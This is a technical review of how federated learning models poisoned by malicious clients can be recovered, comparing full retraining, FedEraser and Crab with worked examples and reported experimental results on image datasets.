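# Recovering a federated model after malicious clients are identified

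## How a federated model is poisoned and why removing the attackers does not clean it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a shared global model. Google uses the method to predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard, Apple to personalise Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank to rate the credit of small firms, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences.

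The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check directly that a contribution is honest. An attacker who controls some of the clients can poison the global model by sending changes that ruin it or plant hidden behaviour in it. Most defences try to block bad contributions as they arrive or identify the clients that sent them. Model recovery aims to restore a sound model after a detector has flagged clients that have already helped to shape it.

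There is fairly little research on recovering a poisoned model. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) sorted poisoning defences by the stage at which they act and placed only one, FedRecover, after training. Other possible methods come from federated unlearning, a related field that studies how to remove a client's influence from a trained model, often because the client has asked to withdraw its data.

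### A training round

Training proceeds in rounds. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, break a round into three steps:

1. The server broadcasts the current global model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), to the clients.
2. Each client $i$ computes a client update $g_t^i$ on its own dataset $D_i$. In the simplest case this is the gradient of its loss, meaning the direction in which the model's error on that dataset rises fastest.
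3. The server aggregates the updates and moves the model a short way in the opposite direction.

With the standard aggregation rule, FedAvg, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\, g_t^i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $|D_i|$ is the number of records that client $i$ holds and $|D|$ is the total over all $n$ clients. A client with twice the data gets twice the weight. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced FedAvg in a slightly different form: each client takes several training steps before it reports, and the server averages the resulting models. With a single local step the two forms coincide.

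Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federated deployment. When the clients are phones and similar devices, there are thousands to billions of them, and the server picks a tiny fraction in each round. Deployments among institutions have at most about a hundred clients, all of which take part every time. Most recovery experiments simulate something closer to the institutional case.

A plain average has an obvious weakness, which is that a single client can drag it anywhere by sending a large enough number. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two alternatives that treat each parameter separately. The median rule takes the middle value among the clients' updates. The trimmed mean throws out a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Suppose there are $m$ clients with $n$ records each, and a fraction $\alpha$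 of the clients is malicious. For strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point), the trimmed mean learns the parameters with an error of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better. So the attackers' influence is bounded, and it shrinks with their number. But "of order" hides a constant, and the constant turns out to leave attackers plenty of room.

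### What the attackers are after

An untargeted attack aims to make the model wrong on many inputs. The natural measure of its success is the test error rate, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of such attacks on robust aggregation rules. In each round, its attacker works out which way the global model would move without interference, then crafts updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction while still getting past the rule. The push in any one round may be modest, but the deviations accumulate. Against Krum, a rule that keeps only the client model most similar to its neighbours, the attack raised the test error rate on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, from 0.11 to 0.75.

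A backdoor attack is harder to notice. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a patch of white pixels in the corner of an image, and a target label. Each malicious client adds the trigger to copies of its training inputs, relabels the copies with the target label, and trains on both the originals and the copies. It then often multiplies its update by a large factor so that the backdoor remains after the server averages all the clients' updates. The resulting model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so its test error rate is little help in detecting the backdoor. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Cao and colleagues leave out inputs whose true label is already the target, since correct predictions on those would count as successes.

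*FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compared an untargeted attack with a backdoor attack on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Training used the median rule, and 28 of the 100 clients were malicious. The untargeted attack cut accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%. The backdoor attack left accuracy at 66.6%, slightly above the clean figure, but the model gave 91.2% of triggered images the attacker's label. An operator who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

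On MNIST, the same backdoor attack against the same rule reached an attack success rate of only 0.5%, even with no detector running. Khan and colleagues call MNIST intrinsically robust, and found that around 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed tested only on it. Much of the evidence on recovery also comes from MNIST and datasets of similar size, and when a method removes a backdoor from an MNIST model, that backdoor may have been easy to remove.

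### Why the list of suspects arrives late

A single odd update is weak evidence of an attack, since honest clients with unusual data send odd updates too. Many detectors therefore watch each client over several rounds. In FLDetector, for example, the server predicts each client's next update from past ones, measures how far the real update is from the prediction, and averages that distance over ten rounds. By default, FLDetector starts judging clients at round 50, because Zhang and colleagues found the first few dozen rounds too unstable. In an experiment where the attack also began at round 50, it could identify the attackers at around round 60. If the attack starts when training does, the attackers can influence the model for at least 50 rounds before FLDetector can flag them.

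FLDetector looks for clients that depart from the training procedure. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that it cannot catch clients that follow the procedure faithfully on poisoned data. Their method, FLForensics, starts only after the finished model is in use and someone has noticed a misclassified input. By then the attackers have influenced every round they took part in. The list of identified attackers may also be wrong. On one dataset, FLDetector flagged up to 20% of the honest clients.

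Cao and colleagues argue that the server cannot reliably go back to a model saved before the attack, because it does not know in which round the attack began and so cannot tell which saved model is safe. A server can instead look for sudden damage. In the scheme of *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients report how well the current model performs on their own data, and the server returns to its last approved model if the average loss worsens beyond a threshold. This should work for crude untargeted attacks, but it seems much less likely to help against a backdoor, which does not change performance on ordinary data.

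### Why deleting the attackers' updates is not enough

Even if the detector is perfect and the server has kept every update, removing the malicious updates leaves the attackers' influence in the honest ones. An honest client computes its update from the global model the server sends, and after the first poisoned round that model carries the attackers' influence. Each round starts from the output of the previous one, so information from every client passes into all later updates. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma et al., 2020) calls this forward coupling, and *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2023) calls it knowledge permeation.

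A model with a single parameter $w$ illustrates the effect. Two honest clients each have the gradient $w - 10$, so their loss is lowest at $w = 10$. One attacker sends $+8$ in every round, regardless of $w$. The three clients have equal weight, the learning rate is 0.5 and $w$ starts at 0.

In round one, the honest clients send $-10$ each and the attacker sends $+8$. The average is $-4$, and the model moves to $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$. In round two, the honest clients compute their gradients at $w = 2$ and send $-8$ each. The average is $(-8 - 8 + 8)/3 = -2.67$, and the poisoned model ends at 3.33. If the honest clients had trained alone, the model would have reached 5 after the first round. Their gradients would then have been $-5$, and the second round would have moved the model to 7.5, which is the value a recovery method should return.

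The server can delete the attacker in two simple ways. The first is to subtract the attacker's contributions from the final model. The attacker moved $w$ by $-0.5 \times 8/3 = -1.33$ each round, so undoing both moves gives $3.33 + 2.67 = 6$. The second is to start again from 0 and replay the stored honest updates, averaged over two clients instead of three. Those averages are $-10$ and $-8$, which gives $5 + 4 = 9$.

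| Procedure | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | 2 | 3.33 |
| Honest clients only | 5 | 7.5 |
| Subtract the attacker's contributions | 3.33 | 6 |
| Replay the stored honest updates | 5 | 9 |

Replay is exactly right after one round because the starting model was clean. It is wrong in round two because the stored update of $-8$ was computed for a model at 2, while the replayed model is at 5, where the correct update is $-5$. Subtraction has this error too, and it also leaves each honest client with the one-third weight it had when the attacker was present.

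The errors also keep growing if training runs longer. The poisoned model approaches 6, where the honest clients send $-4$ every round because the attacker keeps the model from reaching 10. Replay applies those updates without the attacker's interference, so $w$ passes 10 in the third round and then grows by about 2 per round, without limit. With subtraction, $w$ passes 10 one round later and keeps growing in the same way.

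The median rule would have defeated this attacker. The median of $-10$, $-10$ and $8$ is $-10$, so the run would have matched honest training exactly. But this works because the two honest clients send identical updates. Real clients hold non-IID data, meaning their datasets differ in distribution, so honest updates vary and a careful attacker can keep its malicious updates within their range.

Experiments with neural networks confirm the problem with replay. Liu, Ma and colleagues removed one of 20 clients from a CIFAR-10 model, replayed the other clients' stored updates unchanged, and got an accuracy of 0.408. Their own method, FedEraser, which corrects the direction of the stored updates before applying them, reached 0.562, within about half a percentage point of retraining. The removed client was an ordinary one, so replay lost accuracy even without an attack. When Cao and colleagues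 ran the equivalent test after attacks by 20% of clients, the replayed models did little better than random guessing.

Continuing to train the poisoned model without the attacker works in the example, where two honest rounds move it from 3.33 to 6.67 and then to 8.33, on the way to 10. Neural networks recover less easily. Experiments in *Fast, Private, and Protected* showed that after a severe attack, training may fail to restore accuracy even over several clean rounds. Backdoors are a further difficulty because honest data contain no triggered inputs, so honest updates do little to change the planted behaviour directly. Neurotoxin, one of the attacks in the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, mainly changes parameters that honest clients rarely update, so that later training does not overwrite the backdoor.

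### What the server has to work with

When the attack is detected, the server has the current global model. Anything else it has depends on what its operators chose to save before the attack. This stored history may include earlier global models and individual client updates. FedRecover requires the updates from every round, while FedEraser and FLForensics keep them only from selected rounds. However, McMahan and colleagues, who designed federated learning, wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral" and that aggregation does not require knowing which client sent which update. A server that follows this advice has no individual updates to replay or correct.

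Some servers also have a small clean dataset, though Zhang, Cao and colleagues treat this as the exception. Finally, the server has the clients that remain after it removes those on the list. They can compute new updates if the server can still reach them, but phones go offline and participants leave. A few of them may also be attackers that the detector missed.

A recovered model should have a low test error rate and a low attack success rate, ideally as low as those of a model trained without the attackers. Research on unlearning also uses membership inference, a test that uses a model's outputs to infer whether given records were in its training data. If the test still identifies a removed client's records, some trace of that client probably remains. The test is better suited to a client that wants its data forgotten than to an attacker. The attacker in the example has no data, only the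 number 8, so there would be no records to test for.

The task is usually defined as in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026): training stops, the flagged clients leave, and the server must eliminate their contribution without retraining from scratch. Not all researchers accept that last condition, and they take three approaches. The first is to retrain a fresh model with only the remaining clients. The second is to rebuild the model from stored history, correcting old updates or estimating new ones so that clients do less work, as in FedEraser, FedRecover and the more recent scheme in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026). The third is to repair the poisoned model in place, for instance by cutting the connections that carry the attackers' influence, as in *FedUP* (2025).

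## The case for retraining without the flagged clients

Retraining from scratch is the simplest way to recover. The server throws away the poisoned model and repeats the ordinary training rounds from a fresh model, using only the clients that weren't flagged. In the one-parameter example, this gives exactly 7.5, which neither subtraction nor replay did.

Retraining is attractive mainly because the result cannot depend on anything the flagged clients did. They had no part in the fresh model, and they send nothing during the new run. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) treats retraining as the most basic exact method and proves it exact in one sentence. The argument holds for any model, including neural networks. By contrast, Cao and colleagues could bound FedRecover's error only under assumptions that they note may not hold for neural networks.

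Retraining also needs no stored history, so the server can delete client updates as soon as it has aggregated them. This protects the honest clients' privacy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Right to be Forgotten in Federated Learning* that an attacker can use stored gradients to reconstruct a client's private records.

Having less data to train on should do little harm if the flagged clients are a small minority. Suppose the server deletes up to $m$ of $n$ records, even the worst possible choice of them. For strongly convex losses and data held in one place, *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* bounds the retrained model's expected excess loss by a constant times

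$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2$$

Deleting a tenth of the records therefore adds a term of order 0.01.

Researchers judge other recovery methods by how close they come to retraining. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) formalizes this standard by requiring the repaired model's predictions to lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model's on any generic test set. It shows that methods using only gradients on the data to be forgotten cannot meet this standard in general.

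Some faster methods are much less accurate than retraining. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) compared retraining with seven published alternatives for removing one client with flipped training labels from a group of 64. On CIFAR-10, with moderately non-IID data, the retrained model classified 86.9% of the remaining clients' data correctly. The best alternative reached 83.6%, and FedEraser only 24.7%. FedEraser came within about half a point of retraining in its designers' own tests, so the settings may explain much of its low score here.

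Retraining is a useful benchmark for recovery methods, but it doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy, because it keeps the original aggregation rule. Cao and colleagues found that when client datasets differ greatly, the rules they tested produce inaccurate models even without an attack.

### What retraining requires

Retraining requires the honest clients to still be available and willing, which is realistic for a dozen hospitals under contract but much less so for phones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that a server may struggle to recall past clients for any unlearning operation, let alone a full retraining run. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in another survey of federated unlearning, give the absence of earlier participants as one reason retraining is often infeasible. Waiting for the old influence to fade is a poor substitute, since in their experiments a model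 kept what it had learned from a client's data long after that client stopped taking part.

The list of attackers must also be complete. An attacker that the detector missed can take part in every round of retraining, so the server may end up with a second poisoned model. The damage will probably be smaller if most of the attackers have been removed, especially under a robust aggregation rule.

Finally, retraining takes time, and until it finishes, the operator must keep using the poisoned model, fall back on an older one or switch the service off.

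Retraining requires each remaining client to compute an exact update for every round of the original training. Cao and colleagues trained for 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, depending on the dataset. In each round, the client downloads the full model and uploads an update of the same size. In Nguyen and Pham's CIFAR-10 experiment, the total traffic with retraining was 845 GB, or roughly 13 GB per client, for a fairly small image classifier. A hospital's servers can handle that, but a phone has limited memory and battery and often a slow or metered connection, and its owner gains nothing new from the second run.

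### Fewer rounds or fewer clients

Stopping retraining early saves money but leaves the model undertrained. Cao and colleagues tested something close to this on MNIST by running only the rounds in which FedRecover schedules exact updates, about 11% of the total. The recovered models had test error rates of 52% to 68%, compared with 5% to 10% for the full method. *EASE* (2026), a study of removing data from models that match images with captions, includes retraining runs that stopped after 25%, 50% and 75% of the rounds. After 25%, performance on the data the model should have kept had collapsed. That experiment involved no poisoning, but too little training produces a poor model with or without it.

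The server can instead ask clients to do more work in each round. In the default setting of Cao and colleagues, a client processes one mini-batch, a small random sample of its data, before it reports. They repeated retraining with more mini-batches per round, using the trimmed mean after an untargeted attack, and counted the rounds until the test error rate stopped improving. With up to about 30 mini-batches, retraining still needed more rounds than FedRecover. With 50, it needed 35% fewer, so communication fell by 35%, but the clients did about 32 times as much computation (0.65 times as many rounds, with 50 times as much work in each).

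This may be a good trade for institutions with fast processors and slow links, but it is a bad one for phones, which have limited computing power and bandwidth. Many deployments also already get much of the saving, because FedAvg in its original form has clients take several local steps per round.

Nguyen and Pham's own method, PDF, recovers the model with fewer clients. During the original training, the server keeps a running summary of each client's updates to the model's last layer. After a removal request, it ranks the 63 remaining clients, favouring those whose updates agreed with the global model's movement and differed from the removed client's. Only the top 25 take part in the 20 rounds of recovery. On CIFAR-10 with moderately non-IID data, PDF reached 84.1% accuracy on the remaining clients' data, against 86.9% for retraining. With strongly non-IID data, it reached 57.1%, against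 55.3% for retraining. The choice of clients matters, since reversing the ranking in a second test on the strongly non-IID data cut accuracy from 54.5% to 41.1%.

PDF used about 69% less communication than retraining, counting the original training in the total. However, the reported totals match a retraining run in which all 63 clients take part in every round, whereas the original training sampled 16 at a time. The saving would be smaller if retraining also sampled 16. Attackers could also influence which clients the server picks, because the ranking comes from records of the poisoned run. The experiment, which had a single label-flipping client, does not test this.

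### Rapid retraining

Liu, Xu and colleagues still retrain from scratch with all the clients, but try to reach a good model in fewer rounds. Ordinary training follows the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss but not how quickly the slope changes. Second-order methods also use this curvature, taking short steps where the loss bends sharply and long ones where it is nearly flat. The difficulty is the size of the full curvature matrix, the Hessian, which has $d^2$ entries for a model with $d$ parameters, or more than $10^{14}$ for the ResNet-18 network in their largest experiment.

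Rapid retraining replaces the Hessian with the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix. For each parameter, this is the average squared gradient over the client's records, so a client needs only $d$ numbers and can compute them from gradients it already has. To steady the estimates, the client averages them over past steps. The update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\,\frac{m_t}{v_t}$$

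where $B$ is the batch size, $m_t$ is a running average of gradients and $v_t$ is a running root mean square of the Fisher values. The division is separate for each parameter.

The speed-up over ordinary retraining was 7.1 times on CIFAR-10 and over 9 times on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. After 2% of the data was deleted, accuracy on CelebA was 95.98%, compared with 96.41% for the baseline. Each round took about as long as before, so the speed-up came from needing fewer rounds.

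These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about poisoning. The experiments had 10 clients and deleted at most 2% of the records, whereas recovering from an attack might mean removing a fifth of the clients. The convergence proof assumes a strongly convex loss. The update also closely resembles Adam, a standard optimiser, while the baseline used plain gradient descent, so simply retraining with Adam might give a server part of the speed-up.

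In *FedShard*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested rapid retraining with 512 clients and found it roughly three to five times faster than ordinary retraining. They class it as an approximate method. In their test of poisoning through removal requests, the attack scored 22.9% against rapid retraining and 0% against ordinary retraining. The 22.9% is surprising because rapid retraining restarts from a fresh model, and it is a reason to test the method on real attacks before relying on it.

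In principle, approximating the curvature does less harm in retraining than in methods that edit the existing model. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) also uses Fisher values to cut storage from order $d^2$ to order $d$, but it uses them to correct a trained model, so its removal guarantee depends on how well they match the true curvature. When training starts afresh, a poor curvature estimate can slow training or reduce accuracy, but it cannot bring back the flagged clients' influence.

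### Training in groups

If clients train in separate groups from the beginning, a flagged client can contaminate only the models of groups it belonged to. According to *Forgetting to Witness* (2026), KNOT clusters the clients and retrains only the cluster that contains the removed one. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) says this benefits wireless networks because only clients in the affected cluster have to transmit recovery updates. The operator must set up the groups before the attack and save their models, but the server does not need individual client updates.

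FedShard, the method of Wen and colleagues, arranges the groups as a tree. Suppose 27 clients first train in groups of three. The groups then merge by threes into groups of nine, which finally merge into one, with the same number of training rounds at each stage. Removing one client means retraining its group of three, its group of nine and the final group of 27. That is 39 units of client work instead of 81, a speed-up of about 2.1. For $K$ clients, $R$ groups per merger and $P$ stages, the speed-up is

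$$\frac{R-1}{R}\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot P$$

The result is still exact, because every saved model that the server reuses comes from a group without the removed client. Accuracy depends on how the groups merge. Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of a naive version collapsed after each merger. Their full method combines groups with different update directions and adjusts the number of rounds. It reached 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.9% for ordinary FedAvg.

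Poisoning is hard for this approach to handle because attackers can be spread across many groups. Cao and colleagues raised the same objection to splitting in general. Suppose a fifth of the 27 clients are malicious and scattered at random. On average, about half of the groups of three and 87% of the groups of nine contain at least one attacker. The saving over full retraining falls from more than half to about a fifth. Small groups may also be easier to poison, since two attackers in a group of three outvote the honest client under the median rule.

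*Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (Quan, Wu and Montana, 2026) reports a similar failure in FATS and Exact-Fun, two methods that skip retraining when a deletion would have changed little. When 20% of the data was deleted at once, both almost always triggered near-full retraining.

Their own proposal makes retraining cheap by shrinking what the clients train. A large pretrained network stays fixed and turns each input into a list of features. The clients fit only a linear layer on top, by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. With features $F$ and labels $Y$, the best layer is

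$$W = (F^\top F + \gamma I)^{-1} F^\top Y$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both $F^\top F$ and $F^\top Y$ are sums over records, so the server can subtract a client's share and solve again. Subtraction failed in the one-parameter example because the honest updates depended on the poisoned model. Here the honest clients' sums depend only on their own data and the fixed network, so subtraction gives exactly the retrained layer.

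On CIFAR-10, this reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for federated retraining of a similar layer. Quan and colleagues tested ordinary deletions, in which the client itself reports what to subtract. An attacker could lie about this, so after an attack the server would need its own record of each client's sums, or one new round with the remaining clients. The method also cannot clean the fixed network if it was poisoned.

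### Restarting from a saved model

If the server knows when the attack began, it can roll back to the last global model from before that point and retrain from there. In the FLDetector experiment where the attack began at round 50 and detection came at about round 60, the server would repeat about 10 rounds instead of 60. With 100 clients, storing one global model per round takes about a hundredth of the space that FedRecover needs for the individual updates.

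The server rarely knows when an attack began, but it may know when the flagged clients first took part. Any model saved before then is as free of their influence as a fresh one, so retraining can start from it. According to Wen and colleagues, FATS uses this idea by skipping the rounds before a removed client joined. This helps against fake accounts that join late, but not against attackers who were there from the first round.

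The other answer is that the server can test its saved models. The loss check in *Fast, Private, and Protected* rejects a new model if

$$e_t > \gamma\, e_{t-1}$$

where $e_t$ is the average reported loss in round $t$ and $\gamma$ is here a tolerance. A patient attacker could stay below this threshold: if $\gamma$ is 1.1, an attack that raises the loss by 5% a round passes every test, and after ten rounds the loss is 63% higher. Comparing models many rounds apart would expose that attack, but not a backdoor.

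A server that has already caught a triggered input can run it through the saved models and look for the first one that gives the attacker's answer. The backdoor may only become visible some time after the first malicious update, so it would be prudent to restart from a much earlier model. Crab, a later method that rebuilds the model from stored updates, chooses its rollback point adaptively.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* avoids a long search by dividing training into windows and using snapshots from earlier windows to rebuild only the one in which the detector finds an attacker. If that is the first window, there are no earlier snapshots and the scheme cannot estimate the recovered model. Retraining from scratch still works in that case, and it repeats few rounds because the detector found the attacker early in training.

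## Rebuilding from stored updates by calibration: FedEraser and Crab

Retraining discards everything the honest clients computed during the original run. A server that kept their updates can try to reuse them, but replaying them unchanged fails because the clients computed them on poisoned models. Calibration is a compromise in which each remaining client trains briefly on the recovering model to produce a new update. The server then combines the direction of the new update with the length of the client's stored one.

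Liu, Ma and colleagues introduced the technique in 2020 with FedEraser, the first method for federated unlearning. They mainly wanted to let clients withdraw their data, but they also mentioned poisoning as a reason to remove it. Crab later adapted FedEraser to recovery from attacks. It stores less than FedEraser and usually restarts from a later model.

### How FedEraser works

During the original training, the server saves every client's update once every $\Delta t$ rounds. Nothing else about the training changes. To remove a client, the server goes back to the initial model and works through the saved rounds in order, with four steps for each:

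1. The remaining clients download the recovering model and train it on their own data, with fewer local passes than in the original run. Client $k$ sends back the resulting change in the parameters, $\hat{u}_k$.
2. The server calibrates the client's stored update $u_k$:

$$\tilde{u}_k = \|u_k\| \cdot \frac{\hat{u}_k}{\|\hat{u}_k\|}$$

3. The server averages the calibrated updates, giving clients with more records more weight.
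4. The server adds the average to the recovering model, which becomes the starting point for the next saved round.

Here $\|u_k\|$ is the length of the client's new update, so the fraction is a unit vector in that update's direction. A client that makes half as many training passes as before will usually find a reasonable direction but move the model too short a distance, so multiplying by the stored length restores a full-sized step.

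The server can skip the new training in the first saved round. The clients computed that round's updates on the initial model, before any client had influenced it, so the updates are already correct.

The printed averaging formula divides by the number of remaining clients, even though the weights already add up to one. With 19 remaining clients, this would make every step 19 times too small. The extra division is presumably a mistake, since Liu, Ma and colleagues describe the step as consistent with standard federated learning.

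The expected speed-up follows from counting local passes. If the original run had $E$ rounds of $E_{\text{loc}}$ passes each, retraining costs each client $E \cdot E_{\text{loc}}$ passes. FedEraser needs only $E/\Delta t$ rounds, each with a fraction $r$ of the passes, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{E \cdot E_{\text{loc}}}{(E/\Delta t)\cdot r E_{\text{loc}}} = \frac{\Delta t}{r}$$

Liu, Ma and colleagues saved every second round and halved the local training, which reduces computation by a factor of $2/0.5 = 4$. Communication falls only by half, because clients still download and upload a full model in every saved round.

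### The attacker's influence on step length

Calibration removes the attacker's influence from the direction of each stored update but not from its length. The one-parameter example is the extreme case, because a direction in one dimension is only a sign. After the first round, the recovering model is correctly at 5. In round two, the honest clients compute new gradients of $-5$, while their stored gradients are $-8$. Both have the same sign, so the calibrated gradient is still $-8$, and the model moves to $5 + 0.5 \times 8 = 9$ instead of 7.5. Replay without calibration also gave 9.

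The two methods separate once the model passes 10. The following values assume that the server saved every round:

| Round | Honest clients only | Replay | FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 12.33 | 12.33 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 15.22 | 9.44 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 17.81 | 12.04 |

Under replay, the model passes 10 and never comes back. With FedEraser, the honest clients' new gradients change sign above 10, so the model turns back, but it doesn't settle. The attacker kept the poisoned model below 6, so the honest clients' stored gradients never shrank below 4. As a result, the recovering model keeps jumping back and forth across 10 in steps that approach 2, whereas in honest training the steps would shrink to zero.

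Neural networks should suffer much less from this. In a model with a million parameters, an update's length is a single number and its direction determines the rest, so calibration corrects nearly all of the update. Some distortion may remain after a strong untargeted attack, since honest clients send long updates when the model they receive is bad. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact should affect the lengths less, so FedEraser may recover better from backdoors.

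### FedEraser's results without an attacker

Liu, Ma and colleagues tested FedEraser by removing one of 20 clients from models trained on four datasets. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Purchase (shopping histories) and Adult (census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year).

| Dataset | FedEraser's accuracy | Points below retraining | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
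| Adult | 85.3% | 0.8 | 3.4 times |
| Purchase | 94.3% | 0.6 | 4.1 times |
| MNIST | 98.6% | 0.5 | 4.8 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 0.5 | 4.0 times |

The average gap to retraining was 0.61 points, and the measured speed-ups were close to the predicted factor of four. The earlier comparison with replay on CIFAR-10 showed that calibration helped. Liu, Ma and colleagues also compared last-layer weights on Adult, where FedEraser's deviated from the retrained model's by an average angle of about 4°, compared with 10.6° for replay.

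These are good results, but the removed client was honest and held about a twentieth of the data. Such a client pulls the model in much the same direction as the others, so the remaining clients' updates would have had similar lengths without it. The experiment therefore hardly tests the effect of reusing the stored updates' lengths, which calibration leaves unchanged.

The results also vary between experiments. FedEraser reached 56.2% on CIFAR-10 in the main experiment, but only 32.4% with five clients and about 7 points less with 25 in a separate test of the effect of client numbers, so the training settings probably differed.

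The tests of the saving interval are harder to interpret. On Purchase, saving every tenth round instead of every round raised accuracy on unseen data from 80.1% to 92.1%, even though the recovering model took a tenth as many steps. Accuracy on the removed client's records also rose, from 81.3% to 93.7%, and Liu, Ma and colleagues suggest that long intervals may leave some of that client's influence in the model. This seems doubtful, because both accuracies rose by almost the same amount and a longer interval gives the removed client no new way to affect the result. It seems more likely that the model improved in general, though it is odd that fewer updates would cause this.

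Other researchers have had mixed results with FedEraser. *FedUP* reports that, in a test with ten clients whose CIFAR-10 data had the same distribution, FedEraser kept accuracy on unseen data at 56% and, as one would hope, cut accuracy on the removed client's data from 76% to 56%. *FedCARE* (2026), a study of a competing unlearning method, found that FedEraser lowered accuracy on both the data the model should have kept and the data it should have forgotten. Nguyen and Pham's much lower accuracy came from clients with non-IID data. This could explain part of the difference, because a brief round of local training may give a poor direction when each client's data is unusual.

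### How Crab chooses what to store

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Crab, a method based on two observations about FedEraser. Some rounds and clients change the global model much more than others, so storing every client's updates at fixed intervals is wasteful. Attackers have usually done little damage in the first few rounds, so going back to the initial model may be unnecessary. Crab was published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025.

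Crab chooses rounds in batches. The server temporarily keeps everything until the training loss has fallen by 10%, then decides what to save from that window and starts another. If the loss falls by a total fraction $\gamma$ over the whole run, the number of windows is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log(1-0.1)} \right\rfloor$$

A total reduction in loss of 90% gives 21 windows. Loss usually falls quickly at first, so early windows tend to be short and later ones long.

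Within each window, the server measures how much the global model changed from one round to the next, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions:

$$\sum p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_{i+1}}$$

Here $p_i$ stands for the probabilities that the model in round $i$ assigns. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their predictions move apart. By default, the server keeps the 60% of rounds with the largest values.

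Jiang, Shen and colleagues define $p_i$ over the full training dataset, which the server in federated learning never receives. To calculate it, an operator would need a separate dataset or help from the clients.

For each saved round, the server then chooses clients by cosine similarity, which compares a client's update $g^c$ with the aggregate $G$ of all updates in that round:

$$\frac{\langle g^c, G\rangle}{\|g^c\|\,\|G\|}$$

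A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and $-1$ that they point in opposite directions. The server keeps the 70% of clients with the highest values. With 20 clients and 40 rounds, it stores updates from 14 clients in each of 24 rounds, or 336 of the original 800. FedEraser would store 400 if it saved every second round, so Crab needs slightly less storage with these settings.

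### How Crab chooses where to restart

Once a detector has flagged the attackers, the server estimates how much they affected each saved model. For saved round $j$, it first calculates the influence of the stored clients:

$$I_j = \sum_{c} \frac{|D_c|}{|D_j|}\left(g_j^c - G_{j-1}\right)$$

where $|D_j|$ is the number of records these clients hold together and $G_{j-1}$ is the aggregate from the previous saved round. It then repeats the calculation without the flagged clients to get $I_j^-$. If the two are close, the attackers made little difference in that round. Adding up the differences gives the model's sensitivity to the attackers, and the server picks the latest saved model for which

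$$\sum_{i \le j} \|I_i - I_i^-\| \;\le\; \beta \sum_{i \le j} \|I_i^-\|$$

(The paper omits the norm signs on the right, but the comparison doesn't work without them.) With the default $\beta = 0.3$, the attackers' accumulated influence may be at most 30% of the honest clients'. A higher $\beta$ allows a later restart, which saves rounds but leaves more of the attackers' influence in the starting model.

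From there, recovery follows FedEraser's calibration rule, except that each round includes only the honest clients with a stored update for that round. Attackers can therefore affect Crab's result in more ways than FedEraser's. Their influence remains in the lengths of the stored updates and, by design, in the starting model. They may also have affected which honest clients' updates the server kept.

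### Crab's results

Jiang, Shen and colleagues tested Crab using FedAvg with 20 clients over 40 rounds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They made 10%, 25% or 50% of the clients malicious.

A backdoor attack by half of the clients cut accuracy on MNIST to 46.69%. Crab restored it to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for retraining. That gap of about 5 points is much wider than any in the original FedEraser experiments. The attack was unusually crude for a backdoor because it lowered ordinary accuracy so much that an operator would have noticed immediately. After recovery, the model gave about 10% of triggered images the attacker's label, which is roughly the share that truly had that label.

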